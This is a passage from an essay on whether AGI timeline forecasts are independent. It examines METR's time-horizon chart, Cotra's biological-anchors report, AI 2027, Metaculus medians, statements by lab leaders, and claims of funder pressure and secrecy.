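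Some forecasters depend less on METR. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* attributes its updated forecast mainly to several new models that beat the writer's expectations and to demonstrations in which AIs completed very large software projects. It also cites METR's doubling time, but warns that the latest measurement was unreliable. If METR withdrew its chart, this forecast would probably be weakened less than one that starts from the chart.

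### The argument over the chart

People began arguing about how to read METR's chart soon after the original paper came out in 2025. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* complained that forum users were treating a line through few points as proof that AGI would arrive before 2030. METR's paper extrapolated that AI would complete month-long software tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. The post's author thought that important new ideas take at least a month, and possibly as long as a PhD, and therefore read the line as pointing to human-level AI between about the middle of 2030 and 2040. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* also found that many readers thought the paper predicted more than it did.

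Contributors to *AI 2027* replied that they had nearly finished the scenario before METR's paper appeared. One of them said that the paper's chart, which some people used to justify short timelines, had made him slightly relieved because it suggested later dates than his own. His median had moved from 2027 to 2028, partly because of the chart but mostly for other reasons.

In 2026 the complaint's author added a note at the top that read "It looks like I was wrong!" The author was conceding a good deal about the speed of AI progress, but this doesn't show that readers in 2025 had weighed the evidence properly, because people can overreact to a chart that later turns out to be right.

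*How to game the METR plot* made a similar complaint about later results. According to the post, the AI safety community was making "huge updates" based on the chart, even though progress during 2025 had depended on tasks of one to four hours, of which METR had only 14. The post also described two popular safety researchers who had announced massive updates within six hours of the result for Claude Opus 4.5. That was hardly enough time to examine the tasks behind the result. METR estimated the model's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The paper's author who wrote about its limitations for METR had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

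Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unrealistic, that METR timed too few people and drew them from its own circle, and that flawed research can easily persuade experts when it looks rigorous and supports a story they already believe. If that is true, herding could partly explain why forecasters share this input, since a community that already expected AGI soon would quickly adopt a chart that supported that view. However, METR and the AI Futures Project both discuss the chart's weaknesses openly, and nobody in these disputes has produced a better long-run measure that contradicts it.

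Forecasters who share METR's data can also disagree by decades. One parameter in the AI Futures Project's model controls how much easier or harder each doubling becomes compared with the last. The same author at METR notes that changing it can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for choosing its value. In the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need an 80% time horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough, a difference of more than six doublings. Because so much is left to judgement, METR's data alone can't explain why many forecasts are close together. Someone who reuses a whole model also adopts the judgements built into it, unless they choose their own parameter values.

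### Good practice and false confirmation

If METR has the best data on the length of tasks AI can complete, forecasters should all use it, just as they should all use the best available figures for computing power. Ana would not improve her forecast by ignoring METR's chart just to be independent of the people who use it. Epidemiologists in the same country often work from the same death records, and people don't call that herding.

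Shared data also attracts people who look for mistakes in it. METR publishes results that outsiders can analyse, and when an outsider fitted a different kind of curve, METR included that curve among the alternatives it tested. METR found that most reasonable alternatives lower its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons, but the lower estimates stay within the wide error bars. If every forecaster had built a private set of tasks, their errors might have been less alike, but far fewer people would have checked each set.

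Forecasts that share data, models or authors can agree for that reason alone, so their agreement shouldn't be treated as independent confirmation. Epoch faced this problem in 2023, when its raters weighted existing timelines and favoured Metaculus and Samotsvety over Cotra. The weights reflect a judgement about quality, but they can't correct for overlap between the forecasts unless the raters know how large it is.

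Suppose a rater combines three forecasts, giving Metaculus and Samotsvety 40% of the weight each and Cotra's report only 20% to reduce its influence. Nobody knows how much the other two forecasts draw on Cotra's report, but if each took half of its view from it, the report's real weight would be 60%. That is the 20% the rater intended, plus 20% through each of the other forecasts.

Sarma and colleagues warn decision-makers against averaging forecasts as if they were independent, though they give extra weight to agreement between methods. Some of these methods have fairly little in common. AI Impacts asks thousands of researchers for their own estimates, so agreement between its survey and a model of computing power is stronger evidence than agreement between two models of computing power. That evidence would be weaker if many of the researchers had read about the model.

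Confirming METR's trend requires evidence that could have turned out differently even if METR's figures had stayed the same. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asked why AI was not automating more everyday work if it could already do hour-long tasks about half the time. Most emails take less than an hour to write, but billions of people still write them. People may have been slow to use the systems, or METR's tasks may have been unlike most work. METR later applied its method outside software and found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to see and use a computer screen. Results like these are better evidence of whether the trend extends to most jobs than another forecast built on the same 228 tasks.

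## What happened after influential essays and leaders' statements

If many people simply follow a well-known author, their forecasts should move towards that author's date soon after the author publishes it, whether it is earlier or later than their own. For example, a follower who expected advanced AI in 2035 should have moved to a later date after reading Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which put the median at about 2050.

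### Cotra's report

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) forecast when "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive. She compared the computation needed to train such a system with the amount a developer could afford. The affordable amount grows as chips get cheaper and companies spend more, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed. Transformative AI becomes possible when a developer can afford the computation needed to train it.

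Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so Cotra estimated it in six ways, most of them based on comparisons with biology. Training GPT-3, then the most advanced language model, had taken about 10^23 operations. If training requires roughly as much computation as a human brain performs from birth to age 32, the figure is about 10^28 after her adjustments. It rises to about 10^41 if training requires as much as all animal brains have performed since neurons evolved. She gave most weight to three estimates in between, which assumed an artificial neural network about as powerful as the brain. The combined result was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022).

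Cotra asked people not to post her key graphs on Facebook or Twitter, because the report might contain errors and did not give the official view of her employer, Open Philanthropy. In a 2022 guide to the report, Epoch AI thought it likely that the report had greatly influenced AI safety researchers, but that few people had read all 200-odd pages. People who knew its forecast date but not the assumptions behind it could only defer to it.

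People who worked with Cotra's model adopted her way of thinking about the question much more than her answer, and their estimates varied widely. Karnofsky's median for the arrival of transformative AI was about 2060, but he knew several people who concluded from the same analysis that it was 15 years away or less. Alexander entered his own assumptions and got about 2065. Daniel Kokotajlo changed the numbers he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got about 2030.

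A model that can produce dates as far apart as 2030 and 2065 may also let people keep the date they started with. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked Kokotajlo why he didn't admit that the intuition came first and the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, but thought that playing with the model had changed his own, though he said it was hard to be sure.

Critics mostly attacked the structure of the report. Yudkowsky expected the first AGI to come from methods that Cotra's parameters didn't describe. David Roodman reviewed an early draft, in a piece later published as *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, and objected mainly to the report's ecumenical approach. Alexander was nervous that four of the six estimates, some of them very strange, fell within twenty years of 2050, the date everybody else also seemed to favour. The Metaculus median was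 2052, but its users could have read Cotra's report. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2016, before the report was written, had given a date of 2061.

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander traces the model's biggest mistake to its assumption about how fast algorithms improve. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition and assumed somewhat slower progress than the paper had found, about 30% a year. She had warned that she spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. John Crox later checked the assumption using Epoch's data and put the real figure at about 200%.

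The effective computation available for training therefore grew 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra had expected 3.6-fold. A billionfold increase takes about 16 years at the slower rate and less than 9 at the faster one. Crox put the corrected numbers into Tom Davidson's extended version of the model, which then gave 2030 as the date for AGI. This result favors Alexander's own short timelines, but the data came from Epoch, whose staff he counts among the smartest people with long timelines.

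Anyone who took the 2050 date from the report also adopted its error about algorithms, and people who had learned only the date had no way of noticing. A few careful readers had noticed the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist remarked in passing on how little evidence supported the number, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than the report assumed.

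Cotra revised her forecast long before Crox's check. In her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), her median moved from 2050 to 2040, and her probability for 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. The most important reason was that she had switched to an easier target. She had been picturing AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the rest would follow quickly. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten, and had seen AI beat forecasters' predictions on several benchmarks.

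Cotra credited some of these arguments to discussions with Paul Christiano, Kokotajlo and others. Kokotajlo had built his own forecast on her model, and he was now influencing hers. Two months later, forum users told Clarke that they deferred to both Cotra and Kokotajlo, who had already influenced each other's views considerably.

Cotra could not tell how much social pressure had affected her. A large revision would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to move slowly. But most of her friends already felt that AI was coming soon. For two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and very rarely that they were too short. Yet she thought nearly everyone else, including economists and AI researchers, would have said they were too short. She admitted she was less curious about their objections than she should be.

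A reader of the update remarked that Cotra, the staff of Yudkowsky's institute and Metaculus users had very different arguments but quite similar median years. The reader found none of the arguments conclusive and thought everyone could easily be wrong.

Cotra's new date spread with less detail than she had given it. In *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, Stein-Perlman (2022) linked to her update and recommended at least skimming it. One reader asked for the title to mention the median or the 15% chance by 2030, so that people wouldn't think they were safe until 2040.

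### Three later essays

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong, usually known as "Death with Dignity". He presented human extinction from AI as close to certain, and proposed that people try to improve the odds a little anyway. The reaction was one reason the researcher Ben Garfinkel wrote a critical essay about how much people defer to Yudkowsky. Garfinkel thought the post contained no substantial new arguments and would have had far less effect if anyone else had written it. He took this as a sign that Yudkowsky's beliefs influenced people in addition to his reasoning.

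A post without new arguments is a useful case because readers who change their minds can't have been persuaded by the evidence in it. But Garfinkel judged its effect by the reaction around him, and people also react strongly to things they reject. Nobody seems to have recorded readers' forecasts before and after. The post was also about whether AI would kill everyone, so a reader could have become much more frightened without changing their timeline.

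One of Garfinkel's critics thought he had misunderstood the purpose of deference. The critic argued that people should defer to someone like Yudkowsky when deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that his exact probabilities matter much less. The critic also worried that judging thinkers by their track records could lead a community to defer to people who are themselves deferring, because people who repeat the consensus make few embarrassing predictions. Garfinkel replied that people should act very differently if the risk is 99% than if it is 5%. He also thought that people who reach an idea first may have accepted it before the evidence justified it, so they do not automatically deserve the most trust.

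Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in detail in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, that it was "strikingly plausible" that AGI would arrive by 2027. Like Cotra, he added up growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, but he did not use her comparisons with biology. Leading models had gone from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in four years, and he argued that another four years of similar growth would produce a similar leap. Critics replied that training data or electricity might run short, and that extrapolating these trends does not show how much progress AGI requires.

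The essay soon became one of the best-known cases for short timelines. Aschenbrenner's growth rate was roughly tenfold a year, close to the figure that Crox later took from Epoch. Someone who corrected Cotra's mistake about algorithms could therefore have reached 2030, three years from Aschenbrenner's date, without reading him. Both forecasts would still assume that more computation keeps producing more capable AI. Aschenbrenner has since started an investment fund named after the essay, so he now has both money and his reputation at stake.

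*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent in 2027. Its website had almost a million visitors within weeks. Readers could easily repeat the year in the title, but Kokotajlo's median forecast at the time was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was later. One contributor described 2027 as roughly the most likely year.

The most likely year can be well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander's most likely scenario has AGI arriving in 2031, but his median is 2034 and he gives a 25% chance that it arrives after 2045. Readers who took the year in the title *AI 2027* as the authors' best guess would have moved their own forecasts too far, even if they had good reason to defer to the authors. Yudkowsky thought the title gave up credibility for attention. Kokotajlo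 replied that the team would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had objected beforehand, and that in hindsight he preferred "What Superintelligence Looks Like".

A computational physicist who examined the code behind the timelines forecast raised a more technical objection. In one of the two growth curves that the forecasters used, AI's time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. However many doublings there are, their lengths never add up to more than

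4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever it was at the start. When another reader replaced the initial 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median was 2035. Lifland accepted some of the physicist's criticisms. He agreed to remove one argument from the write-up, and a newer version of the model allowed for uncertainty about how quickly the doublings shorten. The physicist thought most of the objections still stood.

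Many visitors to the website probably saw that the scenario came with detailed modelling, but few would have known how much the forecast depended on the shape of one curve. Similarly, people had adopted Cotra's 2050 date without looking at her estimate of algorithmic progress.

The authors have since changed the dates they gave in 2025. Kokotajlo's median for a roughly comparable milestone had moved to late 2029 by the start of 2026, then moved earlier, to mid-2028, by April, largely because of METR's data and the newest models. Alexander now follows the group's current timelines rather than the shorter ones in the scenario he helped write. Where the group's members disagree, he sides with Lifland's later dates. He tends to find Lifland more convincing in conversation, and he cannot fully follow the argument about computing bottlenecks that Kokotajlo's earlier dates seem to depend on.

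### What Metaculus users did

Metaculus users can change their forecasts at any time, so an essay's effects might show up in their median forecast. In 2020 the median was about 2070. It was 2052 in February 2022 and 2033 in early 2026.

The first fall, of about 18 years, brought the Metaculus median almost exactly to Cotra's date. AI researchers apparently saw no reason for such a shift, since they gave AI Impacts nearly the same date in 2022 as in 2016. Something therefore seems to have influenced Metaculus users but not most researchers. Cotra's report is a good candidate because forecasters knew it well. GPT-3 is another, since people who forecast AI in their spare time may have thought harder about its implications than researchers busy with other projects.

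In the second fall, the Metaculus median moved another 19 years earlier between 2022 and 2026, about as far as AI Impacts' researchers moved between 2022 and 2024. Both groups could use ChatGPT and its successors, so shared evidence plausibly explains much of this shift. Deference to Cotra is an implausible explanation, because the Metaculus median kept moving earlier after it passed 2050 and then her revised date of 2040. Some users may have followed Aschenbrenner or Kokotajlo instead.

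A finer test would compare the weeks after each essay with the weeks after a major model release, but three of the four essays appeared within weeks of important AI news.

| Essay | Published | AI news at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's report | 18 September 2020 | GPT-3, about three months earlier |
| "Death with Dignity" | 1 April 2022 | DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, 29 March; Google's PaLM, 4 April; OpenAI's DALL-E 2, 6 April |
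| *Situational Awareness* | 4 June 2024 | GPT-4o, 13 May; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June |
| *AI 2027* | 3 April 2025 | METR's time-horizon paper, 19 March; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March; OpenAI's o3, 16 April |

If the Metaculus median fell in the first half of April 2022, Yudkowsky's essay and three striking results from leading laboratories could each have contributed. The direction of the change would not show which was responsible, because all four pointed towards earlier dates or greater alarm. The effect of Cotra's report is easier to isolate, but a 200-page document takes time to influence people, and many learned of it from summaries published over the following two years.

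People also update late. In *Updating my AI timelines*, a forecaster describes becoming more optimistic about what language models could do after using several of them, including ChatGPT. The forecaster was clearly responding to the technology itself, but attributed the change to earlier ignorance rather than to any major new ability in the latest model. They had already built a forecasting model that predicted human-level language models by 2030, and thought in hindsight that they should perhaps have trusted it. On a weekly chart, ChatGPT would have looked like the cause of an update that older evidence had already justified.

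Essays can also bring new users to Metaculus, which gives more weight to recent forecasts. If someone joins after reading *AI 2027* and enters 2028, their forecast gets the most weight in the weeks that a researcher would want to study. The researcher would have to follow only users who made forecasts both shortly before and shortly after the essay came out.

In one recent case, Metaculus users do not seem to have simply followed a prominent forecaster. In the first months of 2026, Kokotajlo, one of the most prominent forecasters with short timelines, moved his median for the automated coder more than a year earlier. Over a similar period, Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI" moved later, from November 2027 in a November 2025 copy of the site to August 2028 in a July 2026 copy. The predicted date was about two years away in both copies, so users had apparently not seen enough progress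 to bring the event closer, even though METR's new data and the models that impressed Kokotajlo were public.

However, the two questions differ. The automated coder milestone concerns only software engineering, while the Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a set of tests, including passing for human in conversation and playing an old video game. AI could become far better at writing software without anyone arranging those tests. Metaculus users might therefore agree with everything Kokotajlo said about coding and still move their date back. Moving in the opposite direction from him on a question about automated coding would be stronger evidence of independence.

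### Laboratory leaders and eminent scientists

The heads of AI laboratories reach far larger audiences than any of these authors. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that what he calls "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis has generally given later dates, around 2030 or a few years after.

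Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both said in 2023 that human-level AI might be five to twenty years away. They had previously thought it was much further off. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, has continued to argue that language models will not reach human-level AI.

Laboratory leaders see new models early and know what their companies plan to train next. They also need investors and staff, who are easier to attract if AGI is close. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, so there is less reason to suspect a commercial motive for his warnings, but he probably sees fewer unreleased models. LeCun has interests too, since he left Meta to start a company pursuing a different approach to AI.

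Ana doesn't have to work out whether a leader is honest to decide how far to move. She needs to know how much more often the leader would say "AGI within five years" if it were true than if it were false. Suppose she starts at 20%, and thinks the leader would say it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. After hearing it, her probability should be

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%

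If the leader would make the claim only 10% of the time when it was false, the same calculation gives 69%. The leader is equally likely in both cases to announce AGI if it is real, but in the first case Ana would have heard much the same thing even if it were not.

Ana would learn more from the first leader's silence than from the announcement. The leader would decline to say that AGI was coming within five years 10% of the time if it was and 40% of the time if it wasn't, so silence should lower her probability that it is from 20% to about 6%. She should pay particular attention when laboratory leaders move their predicted dates later.

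The same reasoning applies to sceptics. Suppose LeCun would reject a five-year forecast 95% of the time if it were wrong and 80% of the time if it were right. His rejection should lower Ana's probability only from 20% to 17%, but an endorsement should raise it from 20% to 50%. Hinton's and Bengio's statements in 2023 were a little like that endorsement, because both abandoned views they had held for years. But if they changed their minds mostly because of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Ana had already shortened her own timeline because of those models, she should give their statements less weight to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

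All these percentages are invented, and the real ones are hard to estimate because few people keep track of what leaders have predicted. One forum user argued that staff at OpenAI and DeepMind who expected AGI in the second half of the 2020s had been right about recent progress, but didn't take the time to find the interviews. Another had heard that the head of a laboratory once predicted AGI by 2024 and asked whether anyone had a source. People who use such recollections to decide whom to trust are partly deferring to unsourced forum comments.

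There is little direct evidence that leaders' statements have changed anyone's forecast. None of the people Clarke's respondents named most often ran an AI company, and most of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected much slower progress than the leaders did. The clearest example of influence is the prediction that a commenter traced to Hassabis, but that example relies on one person's memory.

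Leaders could still have had an indirect effect. A statement by Amodei may persuade a journalist to write about AGI, and a researcher who reads the article may then try the latest model and shorten her timeline because of what it can do. His statement would have made her update sooner, even though she did not defer to him.

Hinton left Google in May 2023, between two of AI Impacts' surveys. GPT-4 was also released between those surveys, so the shift in researchers' forecasts doesn't show how much Hinton influenced them. LeCun argued against Hinton's view throughout those months, so researchers who wanted to defer to a famous pioneer of neural networks had to choose between the two, and many may have chosen the one they already agreed with.

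## Testimony about community pressure, money and selection

Colleagues can see that a forecaster has changed her date, but only she can tell them whether she did it to fit in. Several people who work in or around AI have described pressure on what they and their colleagues say about timelines. Some say the pressure shortens forecasts, and others say it lengthens them.

### Reasons to say AGI is near

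In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, called short AI timelines a scam. She started from the case of an AI organisation that thought AGI would probably arrive within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, since publishing them might help others build it sooner. A colleague called this a very good lie, because nobody could disprove it, and Taylor thought that was the most likely explanation. She didn't accuse most people of lying on purpose, but thought they mostly believed what suited them without noticing.

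Taylor's main explanation was money. Researchers can ask for more funding for a project that might produce AGI in ten years than for one that might take fifty. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his team would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union later put 1.3 billion euros into his Human Brain Project, which Taylor counted as a failure. Her other example was Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government programme that began in 1982 and aimed to build intelligent machines. In response, American companies set up a research consortium and the US Defense Department started its own large programme. When the Japanese project ended unsuccessfully in 1992, some American computer scientists told the New York Times privately that their colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat to get government money.

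The Japanese case is fairly good evidence that AI researchers have exaggerated how close a breakthrough was when they stood to gain financially. It's much weaker evidence about forecasters today, many of whom don't ask anyone for money.

Taylor also thought the field punished its critics. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI methods of the time could not lead to human-level intelligence. Dreyfus, who taught at MIT, remembered that his colleagues in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, deliberately ate with him in public.

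Taylor's more recent example was Gary Marcus, who had argued since 2012 that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, could not reason well on its own. When he repeated the point on Twitter in 2018, AI researchers replied that others had already said it, that he should offer a solution, or that he should submit papers to an AI conference instead of writing for the New Yorker. Taylor objected that requiring critics to offer a solution also requires them to supply a new reason to expect AI soon.

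These replies are weaker evidence than Dreyfus's lunches, because researchers can find a critic annoying without wanting him to say that AGI is near. One of the replies came from Yann LeCun, who agreed with Marcus about the limits of deep learning and still argues that language models won't reach human-level AI. Taylor herself noted that some of Marcus's critics were arguing against short timelines.

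Scott Alexander replied that Taylor had looked only for bias towards short timelines. He thought the same method would let someone call the Democratic Party a scam because many people support it out of family loyalty, without asking whether Republicans support their party for the same reason. He argued that if someone could write an equally convincing essay about biases towards long timelines, her examples shouldn't change anyone's mind about the overall bias. Taylor answered that she couldn't have written that essay without lying, and that pressure in one direction is real even if somebody later finds pressure in the other.

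Taylor is right that finding an opposite bias doesn't make the first one disappear. But to support her claim that AI estimates as a whole were too short, she would have needed to compare the two. She cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, which fits her theory because executives raise money. But AI researchers had much longer timelines. The 49 who answered a second survey in 2019 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 57 years, so if pressure was shortening their forecasts, the forecasts were still very long.

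The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes a different motive. He thinks experts are reluctant to doubt predictions about AI because they fear looking foolish if the predictions come true. This is close to the models in which people copy others to protect their reputations, but Brooks is describing other people's motives rather than his own. He has publicly doubted the predictions for years, so the fear doesn't silence everyone, though being wrong would probably hurt a famous roboticist less than a PhD student.

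The forecaster Nuño Sempere worried in 2023 about people who updated their views on AI after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many laboratories and safety organisations have their offices. His observation fits three explanations. If Ana moves there and her median forecast for AGI falls from 2045 to 2035, she may have deferred to her new friends, or they may have shown her what the latest models can do. She may also have moved because she was already starting to think AGI was close, in which case her median might have fallen just as far if she had stayed at home.

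### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was a major funder of AI safety work. In December 2025 Yudkowsky alleged that it had based its grants on a median forecast of about 30 years until advanced AI, like the one in Cotra's report, and had promoted this view over ones he considered better. He recalled its staff telling him in person that MIRI's funding would depend on views like Cotra's. Ord's 2017 exercise is evidence against what Yudkowsky thought about people in Oxford, but not against his claim about the grants.

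In a later comment, Yudkowsky called the staff earnest people who had failed at the difficult task of forming beliefs about timelines uninfluenced by "what plays well with our funders and friends". He asked only for evidence from before ChatGPT, because he thought ChatGPT had made short timelines respectable. He wanted to know whether anyone with a shorter median timeline had ever controlled a substantial amount of the funder's money or publicity, not whether the funder had tolerated people who disagreed.

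Yudkowsky isn't a neutral witness, since his institute, MIRI, wanted grants from Open Philanthropy. He may still have been right that Open Philanthropy cared what other people thought. One commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy, in its report on a grant to MIRI, said it could have given anything from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and chose the lowest figure because of the signal a larger grant would send. The commenter had also heard a rumour that academics told Open Philanthropy's staff MIRI's researchers were cranks. But even if the rumour is true, the staff may have worried about being linked to MIRI regardless of their own views on timelines.

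A researcher who had worked at CHAI, an AI safety centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that "about 30 years" was a fair summary of the funder's view in 2020 of how far off advanced AI was. He didn't think this view had made much difference to grants for technical research, because funders nearly always prefer to prepare for AI that comes soon, since their money can do more in that case.

Another commenter went further and thought that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years or at higher risks than Yudkowsky described. The commenter's best evidence was a 2016 post in which Karnofsky wrote that AI was such a high priority partly because he saw more than a 10% chance of AGI within 20 years. The commenter did not go through the grants and acknowledged having evidence for only some of these claims.

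A funder whose median forecast for AGI is far off can still spend mostly on short timelines. Suppose it gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years, and thinks a grant would do five times as much good in that case as it would if AGI came later. The early case contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit of expected benefit and the later case 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so more than half the expected benefit comes from a case the funder considers unlikely.

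The person who oversaw the AI risk grants from 2016 to 2022, apparently Karnofsky, said he had spent a lot of time asking what the organisation should do if only ten, five or three years were left. In 2021 he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. He now thinks it will more likely than not arrive by about 2031, and he accepted that his old timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

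He didn't accept that this made the grants bad. A trader can choose good trades without working out the probability of every future price, and he thought a funder could do the same with AGI. He recalled that many of the people with the shortest timelines at the time would have spent more on alignment research and less on policy, and that some wanted the organisation to give money away as fast as it could. He still thinks that would have been a mistake, even if AGI is now a year away.

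None of this satisfied Yudkowsky. He compared Open Philanthropy to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship, telling the other passengers it has a 10% chance of sinking within a week. He said that when funders mostly expect AGI much later and fund research just in case, the researchers they support tend to write papers that do more harm than good. His critics had good evidence that Open Philanthropy took short timelines into account. Whether that was enough depends on what it would have funded if it had thought short timelines likely, and nobody in the discussion could show that.

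### A report that was ready before ChatGPT

Open Philanthropy published Tom Davidson's takeoff report, which implied a much shorter timeline than Cotra's, about two months after ChatGPT came out. Someone who did much of the engineering for the report said that Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021. By this account, he spent the next year adding features, responding to feedback and checking the results, and the report was practically finished well before ChatGPT. This testimony weighs against the cynical suspicion that the organisation waited until short timelines were acceptable.

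The former CHAI researcher thought that the cynic's story also required Open Philanthropy to move faster than large organisations usually do. Within two months, its leaders would have had to notice that people no longer made faces at short timelines and change their strategy. Someone would then have had to remember the suppressed report, polish it and get it approved.

Open Philanthropy's staff were working on the case for shorter timelines when it was still unfashionable. They had also published a report with a median much later than Cotra's, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign for one date. But an unpublished draft gives a view little publicity, and nobody in the discussion named a grant that depended on it.

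Grant recipients could have shaped their opinions to suit the funder without anyone asking them to. The former CHAI researcher once asked someone at Open Philanthropy what they thought about a particular question. The person refused to answer because they did not want the researchers they funded to adopt the organisation's beliefs. He found this frustrating and insisted that he and his colleagues were too opinionated to do that, but he acknowledged that some researchers might have.

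Yudkowsky remembers staff telling him what they believed and advising him to plan for it. Both accounts could be accurate, since the two men may have dealt with different people. Keeping quiet in meetings can't have hidden much once Cotra's report was public.

The same researcher was sure that some communities had deferred a great deal to Open Philanthropy. He guessed that this was more because its staff had a reputation for thinking well than because it had money. He thought that rationalists, the community around LessWrong, deferred just as heavily to Yudkowsky for similar reasons, and that both groups underestimated how much they deferred. If he is right, asking people whether they felt pressure will miss a lot of deference, because people can defer out of trust without feeling pressured.

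### Flattery that would fit any forecast

Yudkowsky also suspected that forecasters had told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. He claimed that a group of superforecasters had given AI a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter looked up what seemed to be the source and found that the group had given at least a 5% chance.

The commenter also argued that superforecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have predicted training costs closer to Cotra's. In a 2020 report, Cotra predicted that a company would spend $1 billion on training a single model in 2025. Two years later, superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run of 2024 would cost $35 million.

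Yudkowsky answered that the organisation might have wanted forecasters to be more cautious than it was. It had once held a contest for criticisms of its views, and he said all the prize money went to entries that argued for longer timelines or lower risk. The commenter replied that one could just as easily say the organisation wanted superforecasters to sound more extreme so that its own views would look moderate.

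No forecast could count against the theory that forecasters flatter their funder if agreement is treated as flattery and disagreement as subtler flattery. To test the theory fairly, someone would have to state beforehand which answer the funder wanted. Yudkowsky conceded that the superforecasters might have been honest but bad at predicting AI.

Funders can also reward short timelines. One forum user has asked more than five funders about research into making people more intelligent, and remembers every one saying that it didn't matter because AI would come first. A scientist with a 30-year project would have good reason not to mention it to those funders, or to start working on something quicker. Another user replied that most people believe most things based on a general impression, and that this often works well. That is true of many subjects, but people can't quickly check their impression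 of when AGI will arrive.

Money can also make people more independent. Someone who needs next year's grant to pay the rent is less free to announce that they now expect AGI in 2060. Yudkowsky once received a personal gift of cryptocurrency, partly so that he would have enough savings to say what he thought or change his mind.

### Timelines that people kept secret

One commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or regarded as senior advisers. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential. They feared that saying publicly that AGI might be near would convince others that AI was important to get into, but not that it was dangerous. The commenter thought this secrecy had strongly affected what Open Philanthropy believed and said in public.

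No one can check this story, because the commenter also promised not to name the speakers or give any details, but it fits MacAskill's recollection that some of the organisation's close advisers expected AGI in 10 to 20 years at the time. If both accounts are right, people who knew only the published forecasts would have thought that AI safety experts had longer timelines than they did. When some of those experts later spoke openly, it would have looked as if they had changed their minds.

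Taylor had described secrecy that could have the opposite effect. The organisation in her example announced its short timeline but hid the reasons, so outsiders could repeat the date without being able to check it. A respected person in AI safety had also discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments, on the grounds that getting people to think about them might speed up AI. This is among her strongest evidence because it happened to her and she didn't have to guess what anyone was thinking. That discouragement would have kept arguments for long timelines out of public view as easily as arguments for short ones.

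Secrecy also makes it harder to tell who copied whom. Suppose Ben decides in 2018 that advanced AI will arrive in 2030, tells only a few friends, and publishes his forecast in 2023. Chloe, who heard it from him in 2018, publishes the same forecast in 2021. Anyone who looks only at the publication dates will conclude that Ben followed Chloe.

The commenter who described the talk wished that people would publish hashes of beliefs they can't reveal. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can recover the text from the code, but if the author later releases the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Ben could have published a hash in 2018 and proved in 2023 that he had reached his date first.

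He would have to add random characters to the document, because otherwise a reader could calculate the hash for "AGI in 2029", "AGI in 2030" and so on until one matched. He could also cheat by publishing ten hashes for ten different years and revealing only the one that turned out best, so readers would need to know how many he had published.

### Who stays and what they write

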